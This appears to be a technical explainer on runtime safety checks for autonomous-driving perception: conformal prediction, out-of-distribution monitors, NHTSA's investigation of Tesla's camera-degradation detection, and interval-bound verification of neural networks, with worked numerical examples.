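In the earlier classifier example, the network gave 95 percent to "pole", 5 percent to "pedestrian" and less than 1 percent to "cyclist", so their scores are about 0.05, 0.95 and 0.99. If q is 0.97, the output is "pole or pedestrian", which gives the car a reason to slow down. If q is 0.90, the output is "pole" alone.

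The 1 percent miss rate applies to all inputs together, so the error rate can be higher if a system accepts only predictions whose sets contain a single label. If 20 percent of the sets have a single label and all the misses fall among them, 5 percent of the accepted predictions are wrong. Limiting errors among accepted predictions requires a bound on their error rate, called the selective risk.

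### A million cases for one error in a million

The k-th smallest of n scores exists only if k is no larger than n. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, set q to infinity when k is too large, which puts every possible answer in the set. To get a finite threshold, the engineer needs

(n + 1)(1 − α) ≤ n, which gives n ≥ 1/α − 1.

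Guaranteeing a 1 percent miss rate requires at least 99 calibration cases, and guaranteeing a rate of one in a million requires at least 999,999. With only the minimum number of cases, q is the highest score in the calibration set, so a single unusual case or wrong label can determine the size of every future prediction set.

The cases, including the new one, also have to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally probable. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, but successive video frames are not, because shuffling them would break up the runs of similar scenes.

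*Barrier Function Conformal Safety Clearance Certification with CVaR for Driving Trajectory Selection* (2026) deals with this by calibrating on whole drives. It predicts how much clearance the car will keep along a planned path and uses the worst score from each drive as one calibration case. The guarantee therefore covers a whole drive, which is more useful than a guarantee for a single frame, but guaranteeing a one-in-a-million miss rate requires a million drives. A fleet of 3,000 cars, each making ten drives a day, would collect them in about five weeks, so a large operator could do it if it left the software unchanged and had a trustworthy record of what happened on every drive.

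### Good coverage on average

The coverage guarantee is an average over inputs. Barber and colleagues give the example of a doctor whose predictions are right for 95 percent of patients overall but for none of those under 25. A car's prediction sets could contain the ground truth 99 percent of the time and still miss it at every stopped school bus. The guarantee also covers only the kinds of cases in the calibration set. If an engineer calibrates on objects that the detector found, the guarantee doesn't extend to pedestrians the detector missed.

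The guarantee is also an average over calibration sets, but an engineer has only one. With 999 cases and a 99 percent target, the true coverage typically differs from 99 percent by about 0.3 points in either direction. Long, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured the effect in *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, using recorded traffic from nuScenes, a public driving dataset. They calibrated 1,000 times with 1,000 cases and a 90 percent target. Coverage averaged 90.1 percent, but only 55 percent of the calibration sets gave coverage of at least 90 percent.

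This problem is easily fixed by taking a slightly higher score than the k-th. In their test, split conformal prediction drew a circle with a radius of 24.0 metres around each predicted position. With a radius of 24.8 metres, 89 percent of the calibration sets met the target, and with 26.2 metres nearly all of them did. There is no comparable fix for the average over inputs.

### Why no method covers every input

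Ideally, coverage would be 99 percent for the particular image now in front of the car. Vovk (2012) and Lei and Wasserman (2014) proved that no method can guarantee this for every input without assumptions about the data, unless its prediction sets are useless. As Barber and colleagues state the result, a method that predicts a quantity with this guarantee must produce intervals of infinite expected length at almost every input that has no chance of occurring twice.

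To see why, take one exact image x and imagine two worlds. They are identical, except that in the second world the correct answer for x, and for images extremely close to it, is some other value y. If such images are rare enough, calibration data from the two worlds will almost always look the same, so the method will produce the same set for x in both. In the second world, a method that promises 99 percent coverage at x has to include y at least 99 percent of the time. It must then include y about as often in the first world, where y is wrong. The value of y was arbitrary, so the same holds for every possible answer. (Digital images are finite in number, but there are so many that a car will practically never see the same one twice.)

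Barber and colleagues then tried a weaker requirement, in which coverage must hold for every group of inputs above a certain size. An engineer can meet it crudely by demanding a much higher average coverage. For example, an average of 99.999 percent ensures 99 percent coverage in every group that makes up at least 0.1 percent of driving, because even if all the misses fall in one such group, they amount to at most 1 percent of it. This takes at least 99,999 calibration cases and usually produces very large prediction sets. Barber and colleagues proved that, without further assumptions, no method can do essentially better.

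The theorem does not rule out methods that make assumptions. If similar inputs have similar errors, coverage at each input can approach the target as the amount of data grows. But similarity is hard to define for camera images, because changing a single pixel can change a network's answer, as in Kwiatkowska and Zhang's traffic-light example.

### Groups, weights and online adjustment

Engineers can get coverage for each group they choose beforehand by running the procedure separately on, say, night scenes and day scenes, with a separate threshold for each. Each group needs its own 1/α − 1 cases, so a 0.1 percent miss rate in fifty groups takes about 50,000 cases in total. The car must also be able to identify the group while driving, so engineers can group scenes by whether it is night, but not by whether the van ahead is about to turn.

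If conditions have changed since calibration, engineers can weight the calibration cases to match. Suppose 10 percent of those cases involved rain but 40 percent of today's driving does. Engineers then give each rainy case a weight of 4 and each dry case a weight of 2/3, and take q from the weighted ranking. This works if they know the new proportions and if the model makes the same errors in rain as before. Weighting can't help with snow if no calibration case included it.

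Online adjustment, or adaptive conformal prediction, does not require known proportions. The system enlarges its sets after each miss and shrinks them slightly after each success. With a 1 percent target, one enlargement offsets 99 reductions, which keeps the long-run miss rate near 1 percent even when conditions drift. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Motion Planning among Dynamic Agents* (2022) applies this method to motion planning, and *Safe POMDP Online Planning among Dynamic Agents via Adaptive Conformal Prediction* (2024) uses the resulting regions to block unsafe actions.

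Online adjustment needs the ground truth soon after each prediction. When a system forecasts another car's path, it can observe where that car went within seconds. When it assigns a label such as "pole", it may never receive the correct label. The guarantee is also an average over time, so a system can satisfy it even if a burst of misses at the start of a storm endangers a pedestrian, as long as it misses rarely afterwards.

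### Regions around other road users

Conformal prediction suits driving best when applied to forecast paths, because a planner can use the resulting region directly. In *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction*, Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues (2022) take any forecasting model and measure how far its predicted positions are from the real ones on held-out paths. The k-th smallest distance becomes the radius of a circle around each new predicted position. If the car must stay at least half a metre from a pedestrian and the radius is 1.2 metres, the planner keeps the car at least 1.7 metres from her predicted position.

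The pedestrian must be inside the circle at every future time step, so Lindemann and colleagues divide the permitted failure probability by the number of steps. For 20 steps and a total of 5 percent, each circle may miss the pedestrian 0.25 percent of the time, which requires at least 399 calibration paths. The chance that any circle misses is at most the sum of the separate chances, so the whole plan is safe with a probability of at least 95 percent.

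This holds only if a safe plan exists. Forecast errors grow the further ahead the planner looks, so the circles several seconds ahead can become so large that no path avoids them. The planner therefore makes a new plan at every step with fresh forecasts. Lindemann and colleagues demonstrated the method in CARLA, a driving simulator, at an intersection full of pedestrians.

In Long and colleagues' test, the radius of the circles grew from about 1 metre for positions half a second ahead to 24 metres at six seconds, which would cover an entire intersection. They forecast the paths by assuming that every vehicle keeps its speed and heading, so a trained network should need smaller circles. *Uncertainty-Aware Optimization for Physics-Aware Highway Trajectory Prediction* (2026) tested trained networks on highway traffic. Conformal calibration brought their coverage close to the 95 percent target,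 and the regions also grew as the networks predicted further ahead.

Long and colleagues also tested what happens when traffic differs between calibration and testing, keeping the target at 90 percent throughout. Calibrating in Boston and testing in Singapore made almost no difference, because the errors depended on how vehicles moved and not on the city. Results were much worse when they calibrated on vehicles that drove straight and tested on vehicles that turned.

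| Calibration and test | Coverage | Radius at six seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed traffic in both | 90.1% | 24.0 m |
| Straight driving, tested on turns | 66.9% | 20.3 m |
| The same, with a correction for the change | 90.5% | 30.2 m |
| The same, also allowing for an unlucky calibration set | 96.9% | 36.7 m |

Both corrections in the table require a shift budget, an assumption about how much worse the errors can get. In this test, the budget allowed any error to grow by up to 5 metres and 5 percent of the cases to change without limit. The correction then restored the coverage, but someone has to set the budget before the shift happens, and Long and colleagues call estimating it from data an open problem. When they calibrated an image classifier on clean photographs and then added noise, coverage without a correction fell to 87 percent at the mildest level and 50 percent at the strongest.

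*When Environments Shift* (2026) replaces the budget with something the car can measure, such as traffic density. A generative model produces artificial paths for the density the car observes, and the planner calibrates on those. The planner stayed safe under several kinds of change in a simulator, but on a real street the guarantee would depend on how closely the artificial paths resemble real ones.

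The car can also cause the change itself. Lindemann and colleagues assume that the car's actions don't alter how others behave, which they consider approximately true of a cautious car. In *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025) point out that people crossing in front of a slow car are not exchangeable with people facing one that accelerates. Smaller circles let the planner drive faster, which changes what pedestrians do, and those circles may then be too small.

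Their remedy starts with a radius large enough for any permitted plan. After each round of driving, the system recalibrates on the new data and works out a better plan. It then enlarges the radius by the largest change in a pedestrian's path that the new plan could cause. They demonstrated this in simulations of a car with a pedestrian and of a small drone. The method needs a known limit on how strongly people react, and it assumes that a small change in the car's driving has a correspondingly small effect. That assumption may fail for a real pedestrian at the kerb, who may start walking because the car slowed a little.

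### Forecasts of safety from camera images

An end-to-end model may not output forecast paths to draw circles around. Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin (2025), in *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?*, worked with networks that turn camera images directly into driving commands. A second model uses recent images to estimate the probability that the car will still be safe a set number of frames later. They tested this on a simulated racing car, which had to stay on the track, and a small physical car, which had to keep to its lane.

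Mao and colleagues sort the estimates into bins of equal size and repeatedly draw samples from each bin. For each sample, they calculate the difference between the average estimate and the share of cases that stayed safe. The conformal rule then gives a limit on that difference for the bin. With a 95 percent target, the limits held for 96.2 percent of the test samples with the racing car and 98.5 percent with the physical car. The limits averaged about 9 percentage points for the racing car and 6 for the physical car, so an estimate of 90 percent for the racing car typically means a safety rate between 81 and 99 percent. They state that this guarantee applies to the average in a bin, not to a single prediction.

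Some of their models forecast future images and then use a separate network, the evaluator, to classify the situation in those images as safe or unsafe. Forecast images can look quite different from real ones. The evaluator misclassified 0.4 percent of unsafe situations as safe on ordinary racing images, but 53 percent on a set of strongly distorted forecasts. Adjusting the evaluator to each new image, without labels, reduced this to 7 percent.

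## Detecting inputs unlike the training data

The guarantees from held-out data hold only while new inputs resemble that data. If a model was never tested in snow, its measured error rate may not apply in a snowstorm, yet its confidence scores may stay high. Engineers can therefore add out-of-distribution detection, which rejects a prediction when the input frame is too unlike the training data. Much of its appeal is that it needs no ground truth on the road and no collection of the model's past errors. Its weakness is that it detects unfamiliar frames, which the model doesn't always get wrong.

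### Measuring the distance from familiar data

Nearly all the methods follow one recipe:

1. Turn every training input into a set of numbers and summarise them, for example by their average and spread.
2. Compute the same numbers for a new input and measure how far they lie from the summary.
3. Reject the prediction if that distance exceeds a threshold.

Differences in raw pixels are a poor measure of how unlike the training data an input is. Two frames of the same street taken a tenth of a second apart can differ in most of their pixels, while a tyre on a dark road changes very few. Most methods therefore use the network's internal values or its logits, the class scores that softmax turns into probabilities.

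The energy score uses the logits. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2020) proposed it in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*. With K classes, logits z₁ to z_K and a temperature T that is usually 1,

E(x) = −T · ln( exp(z₁ / T) + … + exp(z_K / T) ).

The energy is low when at least one logit is large. In the earlier classifier example, logits of 6, 3 and 1 and logits of 1, −2 and −4 both gave "pole" a softmax probability of 95 percent. Their energies are −6.05 and −1.05, so a threshold of −3 accepts the first prediction and rejects the second. Liu and colleagues compared energy with softmax confidence on a network trained on the ten-class photographs, setting each score's threshold to accept 95 percent of familiar images. The share of unfamiliar images accepted was about 18 percentage points lower with energy.

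The Mahalanobis distance uses the internal values. Lee and colleagues introduced it for this purpose in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018). Let h be the list of values that a layer produces for the new input, μ_c the average of those lists over the training images of class c, and Σ the covariance matrix, which records how much each value varies and which values vary together. Then

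M(x) = the smallest value, over all classes c, of √( (h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c) ).

Suppose a layer has two neurons, each with a standard deviation of 1, that usually rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.9. A frame that raises both by 1 above the class average has a distance of about 1.0. A frame that raises one by 1 and lowers the other by 1 has a distance of about 4.5, although neither value is unusual by itself.

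Reconstruction error needs a second network. Engineers train this network, an autoencoder, to compress each training image into a short code and rebuild the image from it. It should rebuild a familiar scene well and an unfamiliar one badly, so the check measures the average squared difference between the pixels of the original and those of the copy. (Autoencoders sometimes rebuild unfamiliar images well too, and the check then accepts them.)

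Averaging reconstruction error over a whole frame can miss small unfamiliar objects, which is a problem in driving. An object 50 pixels wide and 50 high fills about 0.12 percent of a high-definition frame. If the error there is twenty times the normal level, the frame's average rises by only 2.3 percent, which ordinary variation between frames would probably hide. Comparing errors region by region is more likely to find the object, but it requires many more comparisons per frame, each of which can raise a false alarm.

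If engineers set the threshold so that 99 percent of held-out familiar frames pass, about 1 percent of future familiar frames will trigger a warning. This is the split conformal rule with a novelty score in place of the nonconformity score, so the 1 percent comes with the same guarantee and assumptions. The share of unfamiliar frames that the check detects has no such guarantee, because it depends on what those frames look like, and the engineers don't have them.

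### Recording which neurons fire

*Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns* (Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka, 2018) replaces distances between numbers with something closer to a lookup table. The method uses a common component called a ReLU, which passes positive values on and replaces negative ones with zero, so each neuron is either on (positive) or off (zero). Neurons in the last layers tend to represent high-level features, so their on/off pattern roughly records which features the network found in the image.

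They build and use the monitor as follows:

1. Run the training images through the finished network again and keep the ones it classifies correctly.
2. For each of these, write 1 for every neuron in a late layer that is on and 0 for every neuron that is off.
3. Store the patterns in a separate set for each class.
4. For a new input, compute its pattern and compare it with the stored patterns of the class that the network has just predicted.
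5. Count the positions in which two patterns differ, which is their Hamming distance, and warn if no stored pattern lies within a chosen distance γ.

Suppose a layer has five neurons, and the correctly classified training images of pedestrians produced just three patterns: 11010, 11000 and 10010. The network now labels three new objects "pedestrian".

| Outputs of the five neurons | Pattern | Distance to the nearest stored pattern | With γ = 0 | With γ = 1 |
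|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1, 0, 0, 0.7, 0 | 10010 | 0 | Accept | Accept |
| 0.9, 1.4, 0.3, 2.2, 0 | 11110 | 1 | Warn | Accept |
| 0, 0, 1.8, 0, 0.6 | 00101 | 4 | Warn | Warn |

Five neurons have 32 possible patterns. The monitor accepts 3 of them with γ = 0, 13 with γ = 1 and 25 with γ = 2. With γ = 3 it accepts every pattern except 00101, which makes it nearly useless. Cheng and colleagues choose γ by raising it step by step on labelled validation data until a warning is reasonably likely to coincide with an error.

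Real layers have far more patterns than anyone could list, so the monitor stores them in a binary decision diagram, a compressed form of a yes-or-no table. Lookup time grows at most linearly with the number of neurons. In practice, these diagrams can handle about 200 neurons. For larger layers, Cheng and colleagues monitor only the neurons that most strongly influence the predicted class.

Their first test used MNIST, the handwritten digits. The network got 119 of the 10,000 validation digits wrong, and the published percentages convert to these counts:

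| γ | Digits flagged | Wrong digits among them | Share of all 119 errors | Correct digits flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 766 | 82 | 69% | 684 |
| 1 | 201 | 44 | 37% | 157 |
| 2 | 60 | 19 | 16% | 41 |

Cheng and colleagues highlight the last row, where the monitor gives no warning for 99.4 percent of the digits and nearly a third of its warnings are for real errors. But at that setting it misses 100 of the 119 errors. They don't report how many errors are among the 60 digits with the lowest softmax confidence, so it is hard to tell whether the patterns add anything.

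The second test used photographs of German traffic signs and a monitor for the stop sign only, which recorded 21 of a layer's 84 neurons. Raising γ from 0 to 3 reduced the share of signs flagged from 33 to 4.6 percent and raised the share of flagged signs that were misclassified from 10 to 55 percent. The sample seems to have been tiny, so the large apparent improvement over the result for digits is uncertain. All the published percentages fit a set of 240 images, in which the monitor flagged 79 signs at γ = 0, 8 of them misclassified, and 11 signs at γ = 3, 6 of them misclassified. Six out of 11 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 23 to 83 percent.

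These figures are mainly of historical interest. Both tests used small pictures of a single digit or sign, but a detector in traffic must handle whole scenes with many objects.

### Boxes, bell curves and a proof of silence

An on-off pattern ignores how strongly a neuron fires. A neuron that never exceeded 4 in training counts as "on" at 40, just as it did at 4. A box monitor would catch this, because it checks each neuron against its range of values in training.

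The rate of unnecessary warnings from such a monitor is fairly easy to bound. If a new frame is exchangeable with the n training frames, the chance that it sets a record high or low for one neuron is at most 2/(n + 1). With 100 neurons and 50,000 training frames, the chance that at least one neuron leaves its training range is at most 0.4 percent. Consecutive video frames are not exchangeable, so this bound is not guaranteed to hold for them.

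A single box can also be much too large. Suppose that for pedestrians, either one neuron is near 1 and a second is near 9, or the reverse, and each value varies by at most 1. One box around all these values runs from 0 to 10 in both directions. It includes the point (9, 9), although the two neurons never fired strongly together in training. Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2020), in *Outside the Box*, avoid this by sorting the training values of each class into clusters and drawing a box around each cluster. In the example, two boxes with a combined area of 8 replace one with an area of 100, and the monitor rejects (9, 9).

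Boxes still depend on extreme values, so one strange or mislabelled training image can permanently widen a range. A Gaussian monitor instead uses each neuron's average and standard deviation, and treats values more than, say, two standard deviations from the average as unusual. About 4.6 percent of values from a bell curve lie that far out, so four or five neurons in a layer of 100 will be unusual on an ordinary frame. The monitor therefore has to warn only when there are many more than that. Hashemi, Křetínský and colleagues (2021) reported in *Gaussian-Based Runtime Detection of Out-of-Distribution Inputs for Neural Networks* that this approach did better than monitors based on ranges. On that evidence, the plain box monitor is out of date as a detector, though it is still one of the easiest monitors to prove things about.

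A problem on a laboratory race track motivated *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* (Cheng, 2020). Monitors that worked on digits and traffic signs could raise too many false alarms on a physical vehicle, because tiny changes in the light during the day were enough to produce new activation patterns. Cheng gives 1 percent as an example of an unacceptable false-alarm rate in driving. At ten frames a second, that would be one false alarm every ten seconds.

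Cheng's remedy is to enlarge the record before storing it. For each training image, the method calculates the lowest and highest values that each monitored neuron could take if every pixel changed by up to a chosen amount Δ. The change can instead apply to the values at an earlier layer. A box monitor stores these wider ranges, while an on-off monitor stores both 0 and 1 for any neuron that the change could switch. For example, if the second neuron in the pattern 10010 could switch on, the monitor stores both 10010 and 11010. He also describes a version with two bits per neuron, which distinguishes four levels of activity instead of just on and off.

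The calculation covers the worst case, so it proves that no input within Δ of a training image can trigger a warning. On the track, a network turned camera images into waypoints for the vehicle to follow. The best ordinary monitor warned on 0.62 percent of normal frames, compared with 0.125 percent for the robust version.

Cheng tested detection on scenes that were not in the training data, such as darkness, a construction site and ice on the track. He says the detection rate remained "roughly the same" but gives no figure, and he calls the evaluation preliminary. Some of his other monitors raised no false alarms but gave few warnings of any kind. The proof doesn't rule this out, because it guarantees only that a monitor won't warn about inputs near the training data, not that it will warn about inputs further away, so even a monitor that never warned would satisfy it.

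### Unfamiliar but right, familiar but wrong

The older pattern monitor also came with a guarantee. Cheng and his co-authors stressed in 2018 that each of its warnings is genuine, in the sense that no stored pattern for the predicted class lies within distance γ of the input's pattern. Such a warning signals that the input is novel, but the prediction can still be correct, as it was for 41 of the 60 digits that the monitor flagged at γ = 2.

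In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2023) argue that researchers should judge a runtime monitor by how well it discards wrong predictions, whether or not the inputs are out of distribution. They call this task "out-of-model-scope" detection.

Some invented numbers show how much the two aims can differ. The detector got 20 of the 1,000 dusk frames in the earlier example wrong. Suppose 40 of the 1,000 frames are unlike the training data and a perfect novelty check rejects exactly those 40.

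| | Prediction correct | Prediction wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar frame (accepted) | 952 | 8 |
| Unfamiliar frame (rejected) | 28 | 12 |

The check makes no mistakes about which inputs are novel, but it accepts 8 of the 20 wrong predictions, and 28 of the 40 predictions it rejects are correct. Improving novelty detection therefore cannot change these numbers.

The 28 frames might show people on electric scooters, if "pedestrian" counts as a correct label for them, and the 8 might show pedestrians half hidden behind parked vans. In experiments on popular image sets, Guérin and colleagues found that very good results at detecting novelty could give a false impression of safety. They also found that the monitor that was best at detecting novelty was not reliably the best at catching errors, which agrees with Zhu and colleagues' result for ODIN.

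Monitors also improved when engineers removed the training samples that the model got wrong. Otherwise, the monitor learns to treat inputs the model is known to get wrong as familiar. Cheng and his co-authors had already done this by storing patterns only from correctly classified images.

Novelty is still useful information, even though Guérin and colleagues are right about how to score a monitor whose job is to reject predictions. A measured error rate applies only to inputs like those in the test, so nobody has good grounds for trusting a prediction on a new kind of frame, even if it happens to be correct. In the invented table, 30 percent of the predictions on unfamiliar frames are wrong, compared with 0.8 percent on familiar ones. Slowing down for all 40 unfamiliar frames would be reasonable, given the information available to the car at the time.

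Tracking novelty over longer periods is also useful. The 2018 paper suggests that frequent unseen patterns can indicate to developers that conditions on the road have shifted and the network needs updating. This use tolerates many individual false alarms because developers are looking for a rise in the rate of warnings. If a fleet's monitor normally flags 0.5 percent of frames but flags 2 percent in one city after the first snowfall, the increase is important even if most of the flagged predictions were right.

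### What training data alone cannot teach

Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) showed in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* that, in general, no algorithm trained only on familiar data can get arbitrarily close to the best possible detector for every kind of unfamiliar data, however large the training set.

Their argument starts from a condition that any learnable problem must meet. Write R_in(g) for the expected loss of a rule g on familiar inputs and R_out(g) for its expected loss on unfamiliar ones, and let α be the share of inputs that are unfamiliar. The condition is that for every α,

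the lowest possible value of (1 − α)·R_in(g) + α·R_out(g) = (1 − α)·(lowest R_in) + α·(lowest R_out).

The left side uses one rule for both kinds of input, while the right side uses the best rule for each kind. The two sides are equal only if a single rule can be the best for both kinds at once, or arbitrarily close to it.

This can fail in fog. Suppose a check measures only an image's contrast, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the only mistakes that count are accepting foggy frames and rejecting familiar ones. Familiar frames have a contrast between 0.4 and 1, and frames in a kind of dense fog absent from the training data have a contrast between 0 and 0.5. A rule that accepts everything makes no mistakes on familiar frames, and a rule that rejects everything makes none on foggy ones, so the right side is zero. But both kinds of frame occur between 0.4 and 0.5, so any single rule must get some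 of them wrong, and the left side is above zero.

More training data can't help with that overlap. The better rule rejects frames with a contrast of 0.45 if dense fog is common and accepts them if dense fog is very rare. The training set contains no dense fog, so it looks the same in both cases, and no algorithm can use it to determine which rule is better.

Fang and colleagues also prove that detection can be unlearnable even when familiar and unfamiliar inputs don't overlap, depending on which rules the algorithm can choose from. But they find conditions under which detection is learnable, and they point out that some assumptions behind the impossibility results may not hold in practice. The theorems rule out a detector that works for every kind of unfamiliar input without assumptions about any of them.

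In practice, developers make such assumptions when they decide which conditions to worry about. They can collect examples of fog, glare and dust and train a check to recognise them. The check may work well on those conditions, but it loses much of the original appeal of detecting unfamiliar inputs, which was to catch things nobody had thought of.

### Tesla's check for degraded cameras

Tesla has used a check of this general type in its cars for years. Its Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is a driver assistance system that steers, brakes and accelerates, but a human driver must supervise it. FSD relies on cameras alone. When Tesla began to drop radar in mid-2021, it developed what NHTSA calls a "degradation detection system" and sent it to new and existing cars as a software update. The system is supposed to detect when the cameras' view is too poor and warn the driver.

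NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of Tesla's FSD, PE24031, on 17 October 2024, after four reported crashes in poor visibility. The agency closed that stage on 18 March 2026 with *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), which reports nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes the agency reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, gave no alert until immediately before the crash, or both. Tesla's answers to the agency revealed more crashes in similar conditions, and in each one FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

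Detection helps only if it leaves the driver enough time to respond. A car travelling at 65 mph covers 29 metres a second. If the driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 7 m/s², the car needs about 104 metres to stop, so a warning about a stationary vehicle has to come at least 3.6 seconds before the car would reach it. A driver who has been looking elsewhere needs longer. A check that correctly recognises glare one second before impact would pass most of the tests described above, even though the driver would have no time to react.

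Novelty is also a poor test for glare and dust. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla dated 2 July, describes glare, fog and airborne dust as relatively common during driving, and a large fleet will have recorded a great deal of low sun. A monitor that stored all those recordings would treat a blinded camera's images as familiar and accept them. A useful check therefore has to recognise when an image lacks the information the detector needs, however often such images occur.

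How Tesla's system does this isn't public. The letter names two versions, "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and "Vision Failsafe Ranker", and includes a request for each one's training set size and cut-off. That suggests they are trained classifiers with a threshold, which would make them more like detectors of known kinds of degradation than monitors for anything unfamiliar.

Tesla began to develop an update to the system on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash of the previous November. According to NHTSA, Tesla's own analysis indicated that the update may have affected three of the nine crashes, though not necessarily prevented them, if the cars had had it. When NHTSA closed the preliminary evaluation, it did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had received it.

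In an April 2025 earnings call, Tesla also described a change to the camera input, "direct photon-counting", which it said eliminates the degradation caused by glare. If the claim is right, the cameras would need the check less often in low sun, though fog and dust would still block their view. Changing the images changes the meaning of any score computed from them, so a cut-off chosen for the old images may be wrong for the new ones. NHTSA asks whether Tesla adjusted its cut-offs for this reason.

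The agency also asked about what happens after a detection. In 2024, Tesla changed its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. The agency asked why, and what testing Tesla did on whether drivers would still notice the alert. Tesla may have had a good reason, such as drivers ignoring an alarm that sounded too often, but it has not given one publicly.

Tesla's detailed account of the matter is largely confidential. In its *Request for Confidential Treatment*, Tesla (2024) argued that publishing the answers it had marked confidential would show competitors how FSD works in reduced visibility and how the company investigates incidents. NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) records that a later response is confidential in full. Tesla's general position is better known from other disputes. FIPA's *Tesla granted more time in US investigation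 into its self driving tech*, about a separate inquiry into traffic violations, reports Tesla's argument that it has repeatedly told drivers that the system cannot drive the car by itself and that they must always be ready to intervene.

That argument has some merit, since the driver of a supervised system is still responsible for watching the road. But a driver can see fog without knowing that it has made the cameras ineffective, and the alert is meant to warn them of that. NHTSA also compared Tesla's warnings with its advertising. The July letter quotes a post by Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, replying to someone who had said that FSD struggles in fog, rain and direct sunlight. Musk wrote that FSD "can operate in all conditions".

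On the day it closed the preliminary evaluation, NHTSA opened an engineering analysis, EA26002, the more detailed stage that can lead to a recall. Its opening summary covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles, up from about 2.4 million, and adds six recent incidents that may be related. Tesla's answers to the July letter were due on 12 August 2026, but NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline for eight of the 24 questions to 23 September. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026), written after a crash on 13 October, describes the inquiry as still under way. By early December NHTSA had said that the incident data "raise concerns" but had announced neither a finding of defect nor a recall.

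Nine crashes can't show how well the check works, because they leave out every occasion on which the system recognised fog in time and the driver took over. The count may also be too low. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling prevented it from uniformly identifying all relevant crashes. The most helpful figures would be how often each version of the check was right and wrong, both when it warned and when it stayed silent. NHTSA has asked for these, along with the miles driven with FSD each month and a list of the visibility conditions that the system cannot recognise.

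## Mathematical proof about a single input

A proof is based on the network itself, whereas confidence scores, error-rate guarantees and novelty checks all depend on data about how the network behaved before. The network's weights are fixed numbers, so every output is the result of ordinary arithmetic, and a program can calculate bounds on the outputs for a whole set of inputs, including ones nobody has tried. For a single prediction, the aim is usually to prove local robustness, which means that no frame close to the current one would change the answer.

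### Local robustness as a formula

Let z_k(x) be the network's score for class k, and let y be the class it predicts for the frame x. The margin is the lead of y over its nearest rival:

m(x) = z_y(x) − the largest z_k(x) among the other classes.

The prediction is locally robust with radius ε if

m(x′) > 0 for every x′ in which each pixel value differs from that of x by at most ε.

Proving this means showing that the smallest margin in the neighbourhood is above zero. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a radius of 2/255 lets each colour value in the image rise or fall independently by up to two of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file. The guarantee has no error rate because it covers every change within that radius, whether from sensor noise or deliberate alteration.

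Some misclassifications are more dangerous than others. *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* (Wang, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a stop sign that a network could most easily confuse with "no passing", although confusing it with "60 kph" would be far worse. The paper's method tries to prove that the lowest possible score for "stop" stays above the highest possible score for "60 kph". It allows changes only to pixels chosen for their strong effect on that confusion, so the guarantee doesn't cover changes elsewhere in the image.

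### Interval bounds by hand

A network with two inputs and two hidden neurons is small enough to check on paper:

h₁ = ReLU(2a − b)

h₂ = ReLU(a + b − 1.6)

m = h₁ − h₂ − 0.7

Suppose m is the score for "no pedestrian" minus the score for "pedestrian", and the current frame has a = 1.0 and b = 0.5. Then h₁ is 1.5. The second neuron receives −0.1, which ReLU replaces with zero, so m is 0.8 and the network predicts "no pedestrian".

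Now let both inputs move by up to 0.1. Interval bounds carry the ranges through the network one step at a time:

- 2a − b lies between 1.8 − 0.6 = 1.2 and 2.2 − 0.4 = 1.8, and so does h₁;
- a + b − 1.6 lies between −0.3 and 0.1, so h₂ lies between 0 and 0.1;
- m lies between 1.2 − 0.1 − 0.7 = 0.4 and 1.8 − 0 − 0.7 = 1.1.

The margin can't reach zero, which proves the prediction stable at this radius. The work is comparable to running the network twice.

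If the inputs can move by 0.2, h₁ can fall to 0.9 and h₂ can rise to 0.3, so the lower bound on m is 0.9 − 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.1. This bound proves nothing, but it isn't a counterexample either, because h₁ reaches 0.9 only when a is 0.8, and h₂ reaches 0.3 only when a is 1.2. Interval bounds treat the two neurons as if they had separate inputs. The true minimum of m is 0.2, at a = 0.8 and b = 0.7.

### Splitting cases and drawing lines

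Treating h₂ as inactive and active in turn completes the proof. The first neuron is active throughout, so h₁ is simply 2a − b.

- If h₂ is inactive, m = 2a − b − 0.7, which is at least 1.6 − 0.7 − 0.7 = 0.2.
- If h₂ is active, m = (2a − b) − (a + b − 1.6) − 0.7 = a − 2b + 0.9, which is at least 0.8 − 1.4 + 0.9 = 0.3.

Every input in the neighbourhood belongs to one of these cases, and the margin is positive in both.

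Each undecided neuron doubles the number of cases, so thirty of them give more than a billion. Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026) note in *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every network. Reluplex, which Katz and colleagues published in 2017, first solves the linear equations, then repairs the neurons whose values break the ReLU rule, and splits a neuron into its two cases only when repairs keep failing.

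Bound propagation avoids splitting by replacing the bend in each undecided neuron with straight lines. In the example with a movement of 0.2, the input to h₂ runs from −0.5 to 0.3. Over that range, ReLU never rises above the line that joins its two end points:

h₂ ≤ 0.3 · (a + b − 1.6 + 0.5) / 0.8 = 0.375 · (a + b − 1.1).

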